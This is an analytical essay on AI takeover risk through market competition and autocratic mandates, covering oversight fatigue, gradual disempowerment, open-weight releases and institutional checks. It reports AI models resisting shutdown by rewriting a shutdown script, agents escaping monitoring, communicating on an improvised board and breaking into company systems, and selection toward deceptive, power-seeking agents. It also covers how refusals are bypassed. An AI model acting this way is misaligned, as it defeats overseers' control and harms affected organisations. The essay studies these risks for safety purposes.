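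Human reviewers also often miss dangerous actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to take individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

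An automated check blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so adding a person would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent. Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, since it says that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25 percent more code changes. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working on an artificial project. But Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check.

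Replacing a tired reviewer with a good automated check can therefore make people safer from ordinary accidents. It may not protect them from a takeover, because the check might share the agent's flaw and miss the behavior it is meant to catch. Anthropic's experiment could not test for this, because it used commands that any honest checker should recognize as dangerous.

People oversee AI agents better when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take individual actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often. It concludes that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. The Decoder reports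 that agents were still rare outside software development when Anthropic studied their use. Most of this evidence therefore comes from software development, where workers are unusually comfortable with automation and mistakes are often easy to undo.

### Where the market route could lead

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence that becomes impossible to reverse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and a government funded by taxes has reasons to keep its people educated and cooperative. If machines do the work, these institutions could keep running while responding less and less to what people want. Some states funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens.

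Each institution can also weaken the others. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. If a government taxes those profits and shares them out, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen without any AI planning it, even if every system follows its instructions. A society could therefore be disempowered without a misaligned takeover in the strict sense, but it would have few defences left if a misaligned system then tried to take control.

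In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose work and influence can organise and resist, which could slow, redirect or reverse automation. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could even set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

His objection is stronger in open societies, where strikes, opposition parties and critical newspapers are legal. But a strike is a much weaker threat once machines can do the strikers' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to make protest harder, which would help an autocrat most.

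Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells a more extreme story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that many independent actors have advanced AI and no single one causes the disaster. In the story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people. Their goods are so cheap that courts see no harm to consumers. By the time people realise that the companies are using up resources humans need to survive, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down.

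Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators trying to keep up, but it ends the same way. He argues that competitive pressure can produce this outcome no matter which firm takes each step, so fixing or closing one company would not prevent it. In one version, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind.

The main objection is that this scenario depends on an ordinary alignment failure. If each company's AI really served its shareholders, the company could compete hard and still pass the proceeds on to people, and an AI chief executive could warn the board of the danger. Keeping people alive and comfortable might take very little of such an economy's resources.

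Critch replies that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. A board might at first meet regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. If the meetings slow the company down, the board tells the executive to carry on without them. Every board might prefer that all companies keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one holding them.

Much of this disagreement is about how much of a disadvantage keeping people involved is for a firm. Many firms could survive with costs 1 percent higher than their rivals', but few could survive taking five times as long to do the same work. The disadvantage probably varies widely between industries and is likely to be among the largest in software.

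Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion by applying natural selection to AI. Selection requires systems that vary, pass on their features and differ in how successfully they spread. He argues that AI meets all three conditions because developers build many systems, copy the best designs and abandon the others. An agent that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it. If lawbreaking agents bring in more profit, firms will copy them, and later generations will become more deceptive and more inclined to seek power, even though nobody wanted that.

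In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development so far looks more like breeding than evolution in the wild. People decide which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones, much as breeders have produced gentle dogs. Boudry and Friederich accept that a system bred for war could be dangerous and that a clever one could hide its aims from its breeders. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision could be a grave danger.

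In a later Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry responds to a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens without human control. Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller warns that evolving AI would be particularly hard to control.

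If developing AI systems is like breeding, the traits they end up with depend on who selects them. In a market, many customers select for price, speed and quality, and some for safety. An autocrat might select mainly for loyalty, and so favour whichever system was best at appearing loyal.

### Orders from above

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, is a clear example of the state route. In April 2026 its cabinet announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years. The Dubai Media Office describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". In The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026), the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, calls AI an "executive partner".

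The government will also assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI, according to News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026). This puts pressure on them to adopt it, as competition does on firms in a market. An official who thinks a service still needs human judgement has a career reason to keep quiet, and no ministry can openly refuse. So far this is a plan, and much of the work shifted to AI may be routine, such as renewing licences.

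Rulers have reasons besides saving money to prefer machines. Human officials can take bribes, build their own following or refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems would do none of these things as long as the ruler could control them. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services, and the risk that those people would disobey has limited what rulers can do. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) concludes that automating armies and making repression cheaper would benefit autocrats most and weaken advantages that have helped democracies outperform dictatorships.

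Replacing these people also removes a defence against misaligned AI. A police officer who might refuse a cruel order from the ruler might also refuse a strange order that the AI issued in the ruler's name.

However, autocrats also have reason to fear AI, because Harari argues that they cannot intimidate it. Many rulers protect themselves by dividing their security forces into rival services that watch one another, and they could do the same with AI by using several suppliers. That would help less if the suppliers' systems had similar flaws. China's compulsory checks on AI products before launch may partly reflect this fear, although they also help the government control what people read.

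Fear should most affect how a ruler handles the systems closest to him, such as those that run his guards or intelligence service. A cautious autocrat might automate tax and welfare offices quickly while keeping trusted people around himself. The direct capture of the ruler that Harari imagines would then be harder for a misaligned system, but the system could still gain control of much of the administration below him.

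Armed forces rely on orders from above in democracies too. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together, and aims for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (DefenseScoop, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). One organisation's choices about human approval could then affect a large part of the country's drone operations, though creating the command does not in itself take people out of decisions to use force.

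American and Chinese leaders have both said that people should stay in charge of AI. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

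Neither phrase makes clear whether a person must approve each strike or only the overall mission. An officer who approved hundreds of machine proposals a day would be involved in every decision, but the approval would mean little if officers behave like the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Each side also has reason to doubt that the other will accept slower weapons in a war, so military competition can push states to remove people from decisions, much as commercial competition pushes firms to do so.

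### One loan decision in two countries

Consider how a bank might decide whether to lend to a small company. In an open society with many competing banks, one of them uses AI to recommend decisions and pays an employee to check each one. The numbers here are invented, apart from the last catch rate:

- The AI recommends a bad loan in 1 percent of cases, and each bad loan costs the bank $20,000. A perfect reviewer would therefore save $200 per application.
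- A review costs $50.
- At first, the employee catches half of the bad loans, which saves $100 per application, so the review pays for itself.
- After approving thousands of good recommendations, the employee catches only 14 percent, about the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The review now saves $28 and costs $50, so the bank drops it.

The bank in this example makes a sensible decision to drop a check that has stopped working. A rival that has already dropped its own review can add to the pressure by offering faster answers.

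But the calculation includes only the bank's losses. If the AI turned down sound companies, they would bear much of the harm. If a misaligned system steered credit towards businesses useful to it, such as data centres, the loans might even be profitable.

Competition gives some protection against such errors. A company that one bank wrongly rejects can apply to another, which has a reason to lend to it. This helps less if the banks use similar models, as the firms did in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation. Still, a rejected company can go to a court or a newspaper. An unusual pattern in one bank's lending may also stand out when compared with other banks' lending.

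Now suppose one state bank makes nearly all business loans in an autocracy, and the finance ministry orders it to automate lending within a year. The ministry ranks branches by how quickly they comply. A branch manager may know that human review still saves money but has more to gain from a high ranking. Complaints go to the ministry that gave the order. A misaligned system in this bank could redirect credit across the economy, and no other bank would lend enough for a comparison to reveal the problem.

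The ruler could restore human review in every branch of the bank with one order. But he would first have to hear about the problem, and the bank would still need enough experienced loan officers to review the loans.

### How the two routes compare

| | Market competition | Orders from above |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Often slow at first, then faster as rivals follow | As fast as officials can carry out the order |
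| **Reach** | Competitive industries, including those abroad | The whole administration, but usually only in one country |
| **Visibility** | Many private decisions that nobody adds up | A known order, but failures are easier to hide |
| **Stopping** | Usually needs a rule that binds all rivals | Needs the ruler to learn of the problem and act |

A large supplier can narrow the difference in speed between markets and state hierarchies. Anthropic announced its new default on 7 August 2026 and began applying it a week later, changing how much people review at many companies at once. Its customers could still switch back, which a ministry under orders usually cannot do.

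People in open societies do not automatically know what is happening inside their countries' firms. Pistillo and colleagues criticize AI companies for publishing figures on automation voluntarily, irregularly and by their own measures, and they want the US government to set a minimum reporting standard. The Emirati government, by contrast, announced its target publicly. But a target is little evidence of how well the systems work, which independent journalists, auditors and courts are more likely to uncover in an open society.

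*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, and both competition and concentration of power ranked among the five most severe AI risks. If organisations took no additional precautions, the experts gave competition a 16.6 percent chance of causing, within five years, a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, the estimate for competition fell to 10 percent or less, while the estimate for concentration of power was above 10 percent.

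This suggests that the experts consider the dangers of competition easier to reduce. It is only weak evidence about the two routes, because the survey's questions about competition concerned races to develop and deploy AI, and because power can also become concentrated in a democracy.

### Whether law, insurance and unions can keep people in charge

Technology can become much safer despite commercial pressure, and Boudry and Friederich give aviation and nuclear power as examples. Regulators set standards, passengers wanted safe flights, and accidents could ruin a company. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Rules can also keep people in their jobs. Large passenger aircraft must still carry two pilots, although autopilots do much of the flying, so no airline can undercut the others by dropping a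 pilot.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than reactors or aeroplanes, because it has far more uses and even its makers do not fully understand how it works. Keeping a technology safe is also different from keeping people in charge of it, and not every safeguard does both.

Liability encourages a firm to choose the check that prevents more of its costly mistakes. If an automated check stops 89 percent of dangerous commands and a person stops 14 percent, a firm that fears lawsuits will choose the automated check, and its insurer will probably agree. That may reduce everyday harm while making society more dependent on AI to supervise AI. Insurers also base their prices largely on past losses, and there have been none from an AI takeover.

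Unions have a more direct reason to keep people involved. They can bargain over staffing or strike against automation, and in a democracy they can press for new laws. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that unions lose this leverage as AI alternatives to workers improve. Unions would therefore have to win lasting protections early. Workers in many autocracies have no independent union to seek such protections.

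Regulation can solve the competitive problem if it applies to every firm. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including guarding against automation bias. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring for individuals and decisions about public benefits, but not ordinary business loans. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

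Existing law can also slow automation inside a democratic government. *The Digital Gorilla* notes that American rules on delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions in court still assume that a human official is responsible. A citizen may therefore be able to challenge an agency that cannot explain what its AI did. But those rules could fit AI so poorly that courts struggle to apply them.

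Under a law that merely requires a person to approve each decision, people could keep their jobs without exercising judgement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests limiting how many cases each reviewer handles, planting known errors to measure how many reviewers catch, and reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest regular rotation and pauses that make reviewers think before they approve.

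These measures cost money, so firms in a competitive market are unlikely to maintain them unless their rivals must do the same. An autocratic government could impose them more quickly, and a ruler who feared his own AI systems would have good reason to do so. But he would have to rely on officials who had earned promotion by automating their departments to report that the reviewers were missing most of the errors.

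## Open-weight models in open and closed political systems

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, whereas a firm or ministry that has removed people from its decisions can usually bring them back, even if retraining them takes years. At the end of 2026, the strongest open-weight models come from China, although sceptics count open-weight releases among the weaknesses of open societies, where nobody has authority over every developer.

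### What a developer gives up

When a company keeps a model's weights private, customers send requests to servers the company controls, so it can filter requests, ban users, repair faults and withdraw the model. Anthropic disabled its Fable and Mythos models worldwide when the US government restricted them in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

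Nobody can reliably withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Suppose 10,000 organisations have downloaded a model and its developer asks them all to delete it. If 99 percent comply, 100 copies remain, any of which can be copied again.

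The weights do not include the filters on the company's servers. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

### Misuse and takeover

Most warnings about open weights concern misuse, such as a criminal removing a model's safeguards and using it to attack a hospital. But releasing weights also makes a misaligned takeover more likely, in several ways:

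- A closed model that wanted to run beyond its developer's reach would first have to steal its own weights. Published weights are already out.
- If the developer later finds that the model hides its aims, it can correct its own copy but not anybody else's.
- Users can retrain the model and make it less obedient, on purpose or by accident.
- Shutting the model down requires the cooperation of everyone who runs it.

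Closed models can escape oversight too, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but their developer can cut them off as long as they depend on its servers.

In a test relevant to AI takeover, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of cases without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters, so the higher figure better reflects how downloaded copies behave. Tampering with a script in a test still falls far short of escaping.

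A published model also does nothing until somebody runs it, and that person can normally turn it off. Publishing a model's weights makes the first two of the four stages of a takeover more likely and the last harder to prevent. It probably matters less at the third stage, because it does not give an AI money, allies or authority.

### Who publishes their models

| Developer | Country | What it does with its weights |
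|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Keeps them private |
| OpenAI | United States | Keeps its best models private; published the weaker gpt-oss-120b in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Keeps Gemini private; publishes the smaller Gemma models |
| Meta | United States | Keeps its Muse Spark model private |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Published Inkling in July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | Publishes its main models |
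| Moonshot AI | China | Published Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | China | Publishes its GLM models |
| Alibaba | China | Kept the best Qwen 3.6 model private, then published Qwen 3.8 Max |

Most of the American entries come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The investor Tunguz lists Inkling among the summer's open releases.

An autocracy is therefore the main source of a risk that sceptics associate with pluralism. But China's AI industry has many competing companies, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese labs initially built on open models from Meta, an American company. A company's position in the AI race may explain its release policy better than its country's political system does. A leading company can charge for access to capabilities nobody else has, while a company that is behind gives up less by publishing its models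 and gains attention.

### Why Chinese companies publish and Beijing lets them

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes why Chinese start-ups and the Chinese state favor open-weight models. Publishing weights helps the start-ups attract investors and talent. American export controls also leave them short of chips, so they struggle to serve many customers while training their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the models on their own chips. For the state, open models spread Chinese technology around the world, may bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut the prices of American rivals.

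President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech in July 2026, but also called for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these aims. It could stop open-weight releases, and he suggests several reasons why it hasn't. Officials are confident that they can control what happens online at home. Foreign states could already attack Chinese networks, so a stronger open model would only change an existing danger. And because Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones, officials may expect the Americans to run into any loss of control first, leaving China time to block its next release.

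This last reason has two weaknesses. An American accident could show what similarly capable models might do, but a Chinese model could have a flaw that the American one lacked. Blocking the next release would do nothing about copies of the previous one.

### Recent moves to restrict releases

Chinese officials have begun to consider limits. In May 2026, a roundtable of legal experts proposed that companies should not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or should restrict them to domestic use. The Commerce Ministry then met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times.

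On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models and AI agents. Companies would have to register before exporting them. The rules would cover transferring a model abroad but not letting foreigners use it online, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). They would therefore control transfers, which nobody can reverse, although the government's stated concerns are data, sensitive uses and computing power. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to publish, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and quoted in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

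DeepSeek had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in mid-2026. On 3 December it published a policy for deciding which weights to release. It will compare each new model with the best open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control, which includes self-replication. The result in each area determines the conditions:

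- **L1, weaker than the best open model:** DeepSeek can publish under its standard procedures.
- **L2, at least as strong as the best open model but weaker than the leading closed ones:** DeepSeek must check the model against its red lines, reduce the risks, test it without filters and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3, as strong as the leading closed models:** DeepSeek can publish only if its analysis documents a safety margin below critical thresholds.

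The lowest tier makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment, since a criminal gains little from a model weaker than one already available, but the weaker model might also be less obedient. If a careless rival published a dangerous model, DeepSeek could release slightly weaker ones under its ordinary procedures. The policy relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek could weaken it later, as American companies have weakened theirs.

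The US government does less to oversee open models than closed ones. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can submit closed models for review under a voluntary White House framework, which states that it does not restrict open models after their release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model to pass safety tests, including tests for loss of human control, before companies can offer it on the American market.

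### The dispute over distillation

Developers in an autocracy can also use a democracy's closed models to train open ones. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

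Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that in July Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the US government is right, American companies can keep their weights private and still see some of their models' abilities reappear in open models a few months later, without the filters. They could slow this by detecting and blocking suspicious customers, which would also make Chinese releases less capable. But a company that has to attract millions of customers cannot easily tell which of them are collecting answers to train a rival model.

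### How far behind open models are

The lag in this table is the time since closed models reached a similar level:

| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
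| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

The CAISI figure for GLM-5.2 follows from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which rated the model about level with one that OpenAI had released six months earlier. The October result appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Cyber skills matter for takeover because an escaping AI would probably need to break into other computers. AISI found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability through most of 2025, and the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. Clark (2026) warns in *Import AI 465* that the best models developers can control are losing their lead over the best open models, which nobody controls.

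*How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to do well on tests they have seen, which could explain the difference.

Kimi K3 is an extreme example. It ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for general text in Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But when British and American government testers gave it 41 security flaws from the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, it could not use any of them to run arbitrary code; the best closed models, with their external safeguards switched off, did so with 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide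 margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That would make sense if the public versions of closed models had refused to produce such attacks, leaving Kimi few examples to learn from.

### Safeguards on open models

Refusals by open models did little to hinder AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did. CAISI considers these results a lower bound on how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse, because users can also remove its refusals.

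These tests measure whether a model will help a person do harm. A model could refuse every request for a weapon and still resist being shut down, or help any criminal who asked and still shut down when told to. Developers and governments publish far fewer results like Concordia's, which concern what a model does on its own initiative.

### What governments can control after a release

A government that wants to limit the use of a published model can control the computers that run it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that running an open model at large scale takes specialised chips, usually in big data centres, which most people cannot afford. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer has. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough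 for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less, so controls on large data centres can only temporarily contain any given level of ability.

China has more control over hosting and users at home. Its compulsory security assessments also cover public AI services built on open models. People must verify their identity to go online or use the large platforms, and the state monitors their activity there. Webster thinks this is why officials do not fear that dissidents will use open models against the Communist Party. The same surveillance might catch a rogue AI that tried to influence millions of people. It would probably be less useful against an AI operating inside the state's own offices, because the authorities designed it to watch citizens.

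The United States can restrict exports of advanced chips, which limits how many copies of a model other countries can run, but it has less control over what Americans do with a model they have downloaded. It could order an American website such as Hugging Face, where CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, to remove the weights, though the order might face a court challenge.

Licences are a weaker tool in both countries. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, while Moonshot seeks, under its own licence, a share of the revenue from other companies that host Kimi K3. A company that breaks such terms risks a lawsuit, but that threat would not deter a misaligned AI.

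Once a model's weights are public, neither China nor an open society can delete copies held in other countries. China can therefore limit some of the danger at home while its companies spread it abroad. An open society that keeps its own models closed is still exposed, because its citizens can download Chinese ones. Whether a country releases open weights is therefore a better indicator of the risk it creates for the world than of its own exposure.

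### Training with no one in charge

Controls on data centres would matter less if people could pool ordinary computers over the internet. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute computers and nobody is in charge. Both usually involve training copies of the model on different data and regularly combining the results. New methods can cut the communication this requires by a factor of up to 500. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates over the internet only once every 38 minutes.

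In a fully decentralised network, the remaining computers would reorganise automatically when others dropped out, and there would be no central operator for governments to shut down. Running a model could also become decentralised in this way. A state that closely controls its internet might find participants within its borders more easily, but the network could continue in other countries.

When Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, no network was fully decentralised, and the largest such projects had trained models of around 10 billion parameters, 1/280 the size of Kimi K3. They expect big companies to adopt any useful improvement and stay ahead. A more immediate concern may be that a developer could split a large training run among several cloud providers so that no part is big enough to trigger regulation.

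### The case for openness

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, whereas METR could study Anthropic's systems only on terms that Anthropic accepted. Independent examination is especially valuable when the developer is in an autocracy, where employees and journalists may be unable to report problems.

Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a gang of extortionists can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

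Openness also spreads power. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios, credits open-weight models with preventing power from becoming concentrated, but says that societies then need strong defences. Spreading power helps against takeover if it means that an AI has to capture more than a single company or ruler. But people who can download a model but can't afford to run it gain little power, and widespread use of a single model brings back the problem of common-cause failure.

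Gan's model adds an argument about speed. Suppose every lab publishes all its findings about making AI more capable as soon as it has them. All N labs then work from one shared frontier, which moves according to the average share of computing power, z, that they devote to capability research:

z = (x₁ + x₂ + ... + x_N) / N

When N labs share a frontier, a lab that does more research brings the next advance forward for everyone. It cannot get ahead, so its chance of winning the prize stays at 1/N. This removes both the contest and the hazard externality. Each lab still counts only 1/N of the danger it adds, but its research also has only 1/N of the effect on timing, so it weighs benefit against danger as the whole group would. In Gan's main scenario, three labs would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

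Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this:

- **They come late.** If one of three labs published everything six months after its discovery and kept that head start, its chance of the prize would be about 44 percent instead of 33, so it would still have a reason to race.
- **Labs keep some research private**, which lets them get ahead again.
- **Findings also reach foreign rivals**, and the model does not include them.

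Today's releases are even further from the ideal. Weights reveal what a lab has built but not everything it learned in the process, and the leading American labs publish neither the weights of their best models nor what they learned in building them. When a Chinese company six months behind publishes its weights, that does not reduce the leader's head start. The model also includes only the danger from the labs' own frontier systems, not from copies other people run.

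### The level of capability that would change the balance

For misuse, the balance may already be shifting. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

The critical level of capability is higher for takeover. A model would reach it if, with its safeguards removed, it could obtain computing power, copy itself there and keep those copies running while people with better closed models tried to remove them. Until a model can do this, each copy depends on somebody who pays for the hardware and can turn it off. Once it can, publishing its weights could make a loss of control permanent, and benefits such as outside scrutiny would no longer be worth the risk.

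Open models seemed to be below the critical level in 2026. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 steps on average, even though the network had no active defenders. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack but failed on the harder browser flaws. Better defences would raise the critical level, while it would be lower if such a model could run on ordinary home computers, because there would be far more places to hide.

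Closed models will probably reach dangerous capabilities before open-weight models do. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, developers and governments that test the closed models will have about that long to stop the release of an open equivalent. Beijing could stop its companies with a single order, but it would have to believe a warning from its main rival.

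## Whether many centres of power can stop an AI that seeks control

Harari's case for democracies mainly concerns the third stage of a takeover, when an AI system that already has a foothold tries to gain control of the whole society. He expects many American institutions, from Congress to the press, to oppose it. To stop the AI, at least one of them would have to notice what it was doing, decide to act, and cut off its access to computers or money, or get someone else to do so.

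### What each institution could do

The times in this table are rough estimates. The last three rows apply to an autocracy and the rest to a country like the United States.

| Who | What they could do | What they would need | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Ban the system or cut off its funding | A majority, and officials who enforce the vote | Months or years |
| Courts | Order a company or agency to stop | Somebody to bring a case | Days to months |
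| State governments | Investigate, sue or send police to a data centre | Evidence and legal grounds | Days to months |
| News media | Alert everybody else | A source | Hours to weeks |
| The company running the system | Shut it down | Staff who recognise the danger | Seconds to weeks |
| Other companies | Block its accounts, payments or connections | Signs of trouble on their own systems | Minutes to days |
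| Associations | Sue, protest or strike | Members who agree | Days to months |
| Security service | Seize the data centre | The ruler's approval, or the nerve to act without it | Hours |
| Ruling party's leaders | Overrule or remove the ruler | Enough members who trust one another | Days to years |
| Rival factions | Disobey orders or stage a coup | Secrecy and armed supporters | Hours, after long preparation |

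Most of the bodies on Harari's list cannot switch a computer off themselves. Congress can ban a system and a newspaper can expose it, but an engineer, a cloud company or a police officer still has to disconnect it. Some American lawmakers want a "kill switch" for AI. DW explains that the AI company would disable or slow down a number of technical processes, rather than flip a physical switch. In July 2026, US law did not require developers to be able to do this, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

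### How institutions reacted in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how long some of these steps take. The agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, not to take over a country, but nobody outside OpenAI knew that at first. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the warnings the company missed.

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board. It also saw agents going onto the internet without permission.
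- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- **Mid-July:** Agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. The company detected them, removed them and told the public on 16 July.
- **19 July:** Agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.
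- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.
- **23 July:** Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress.
- **Late August:** Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.
- **Late November:** The bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

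Involving a second company helped. Hugging Face had its own monitoring and its own reasons to worry, and it acted on an attack that grew out of behavior OpenAI's staff had allowed to continue. But it could protect only its own systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, so it could not ask the right company to stop the agents. Three days after the disclosure, the agents were breaking into OpenAI itself.

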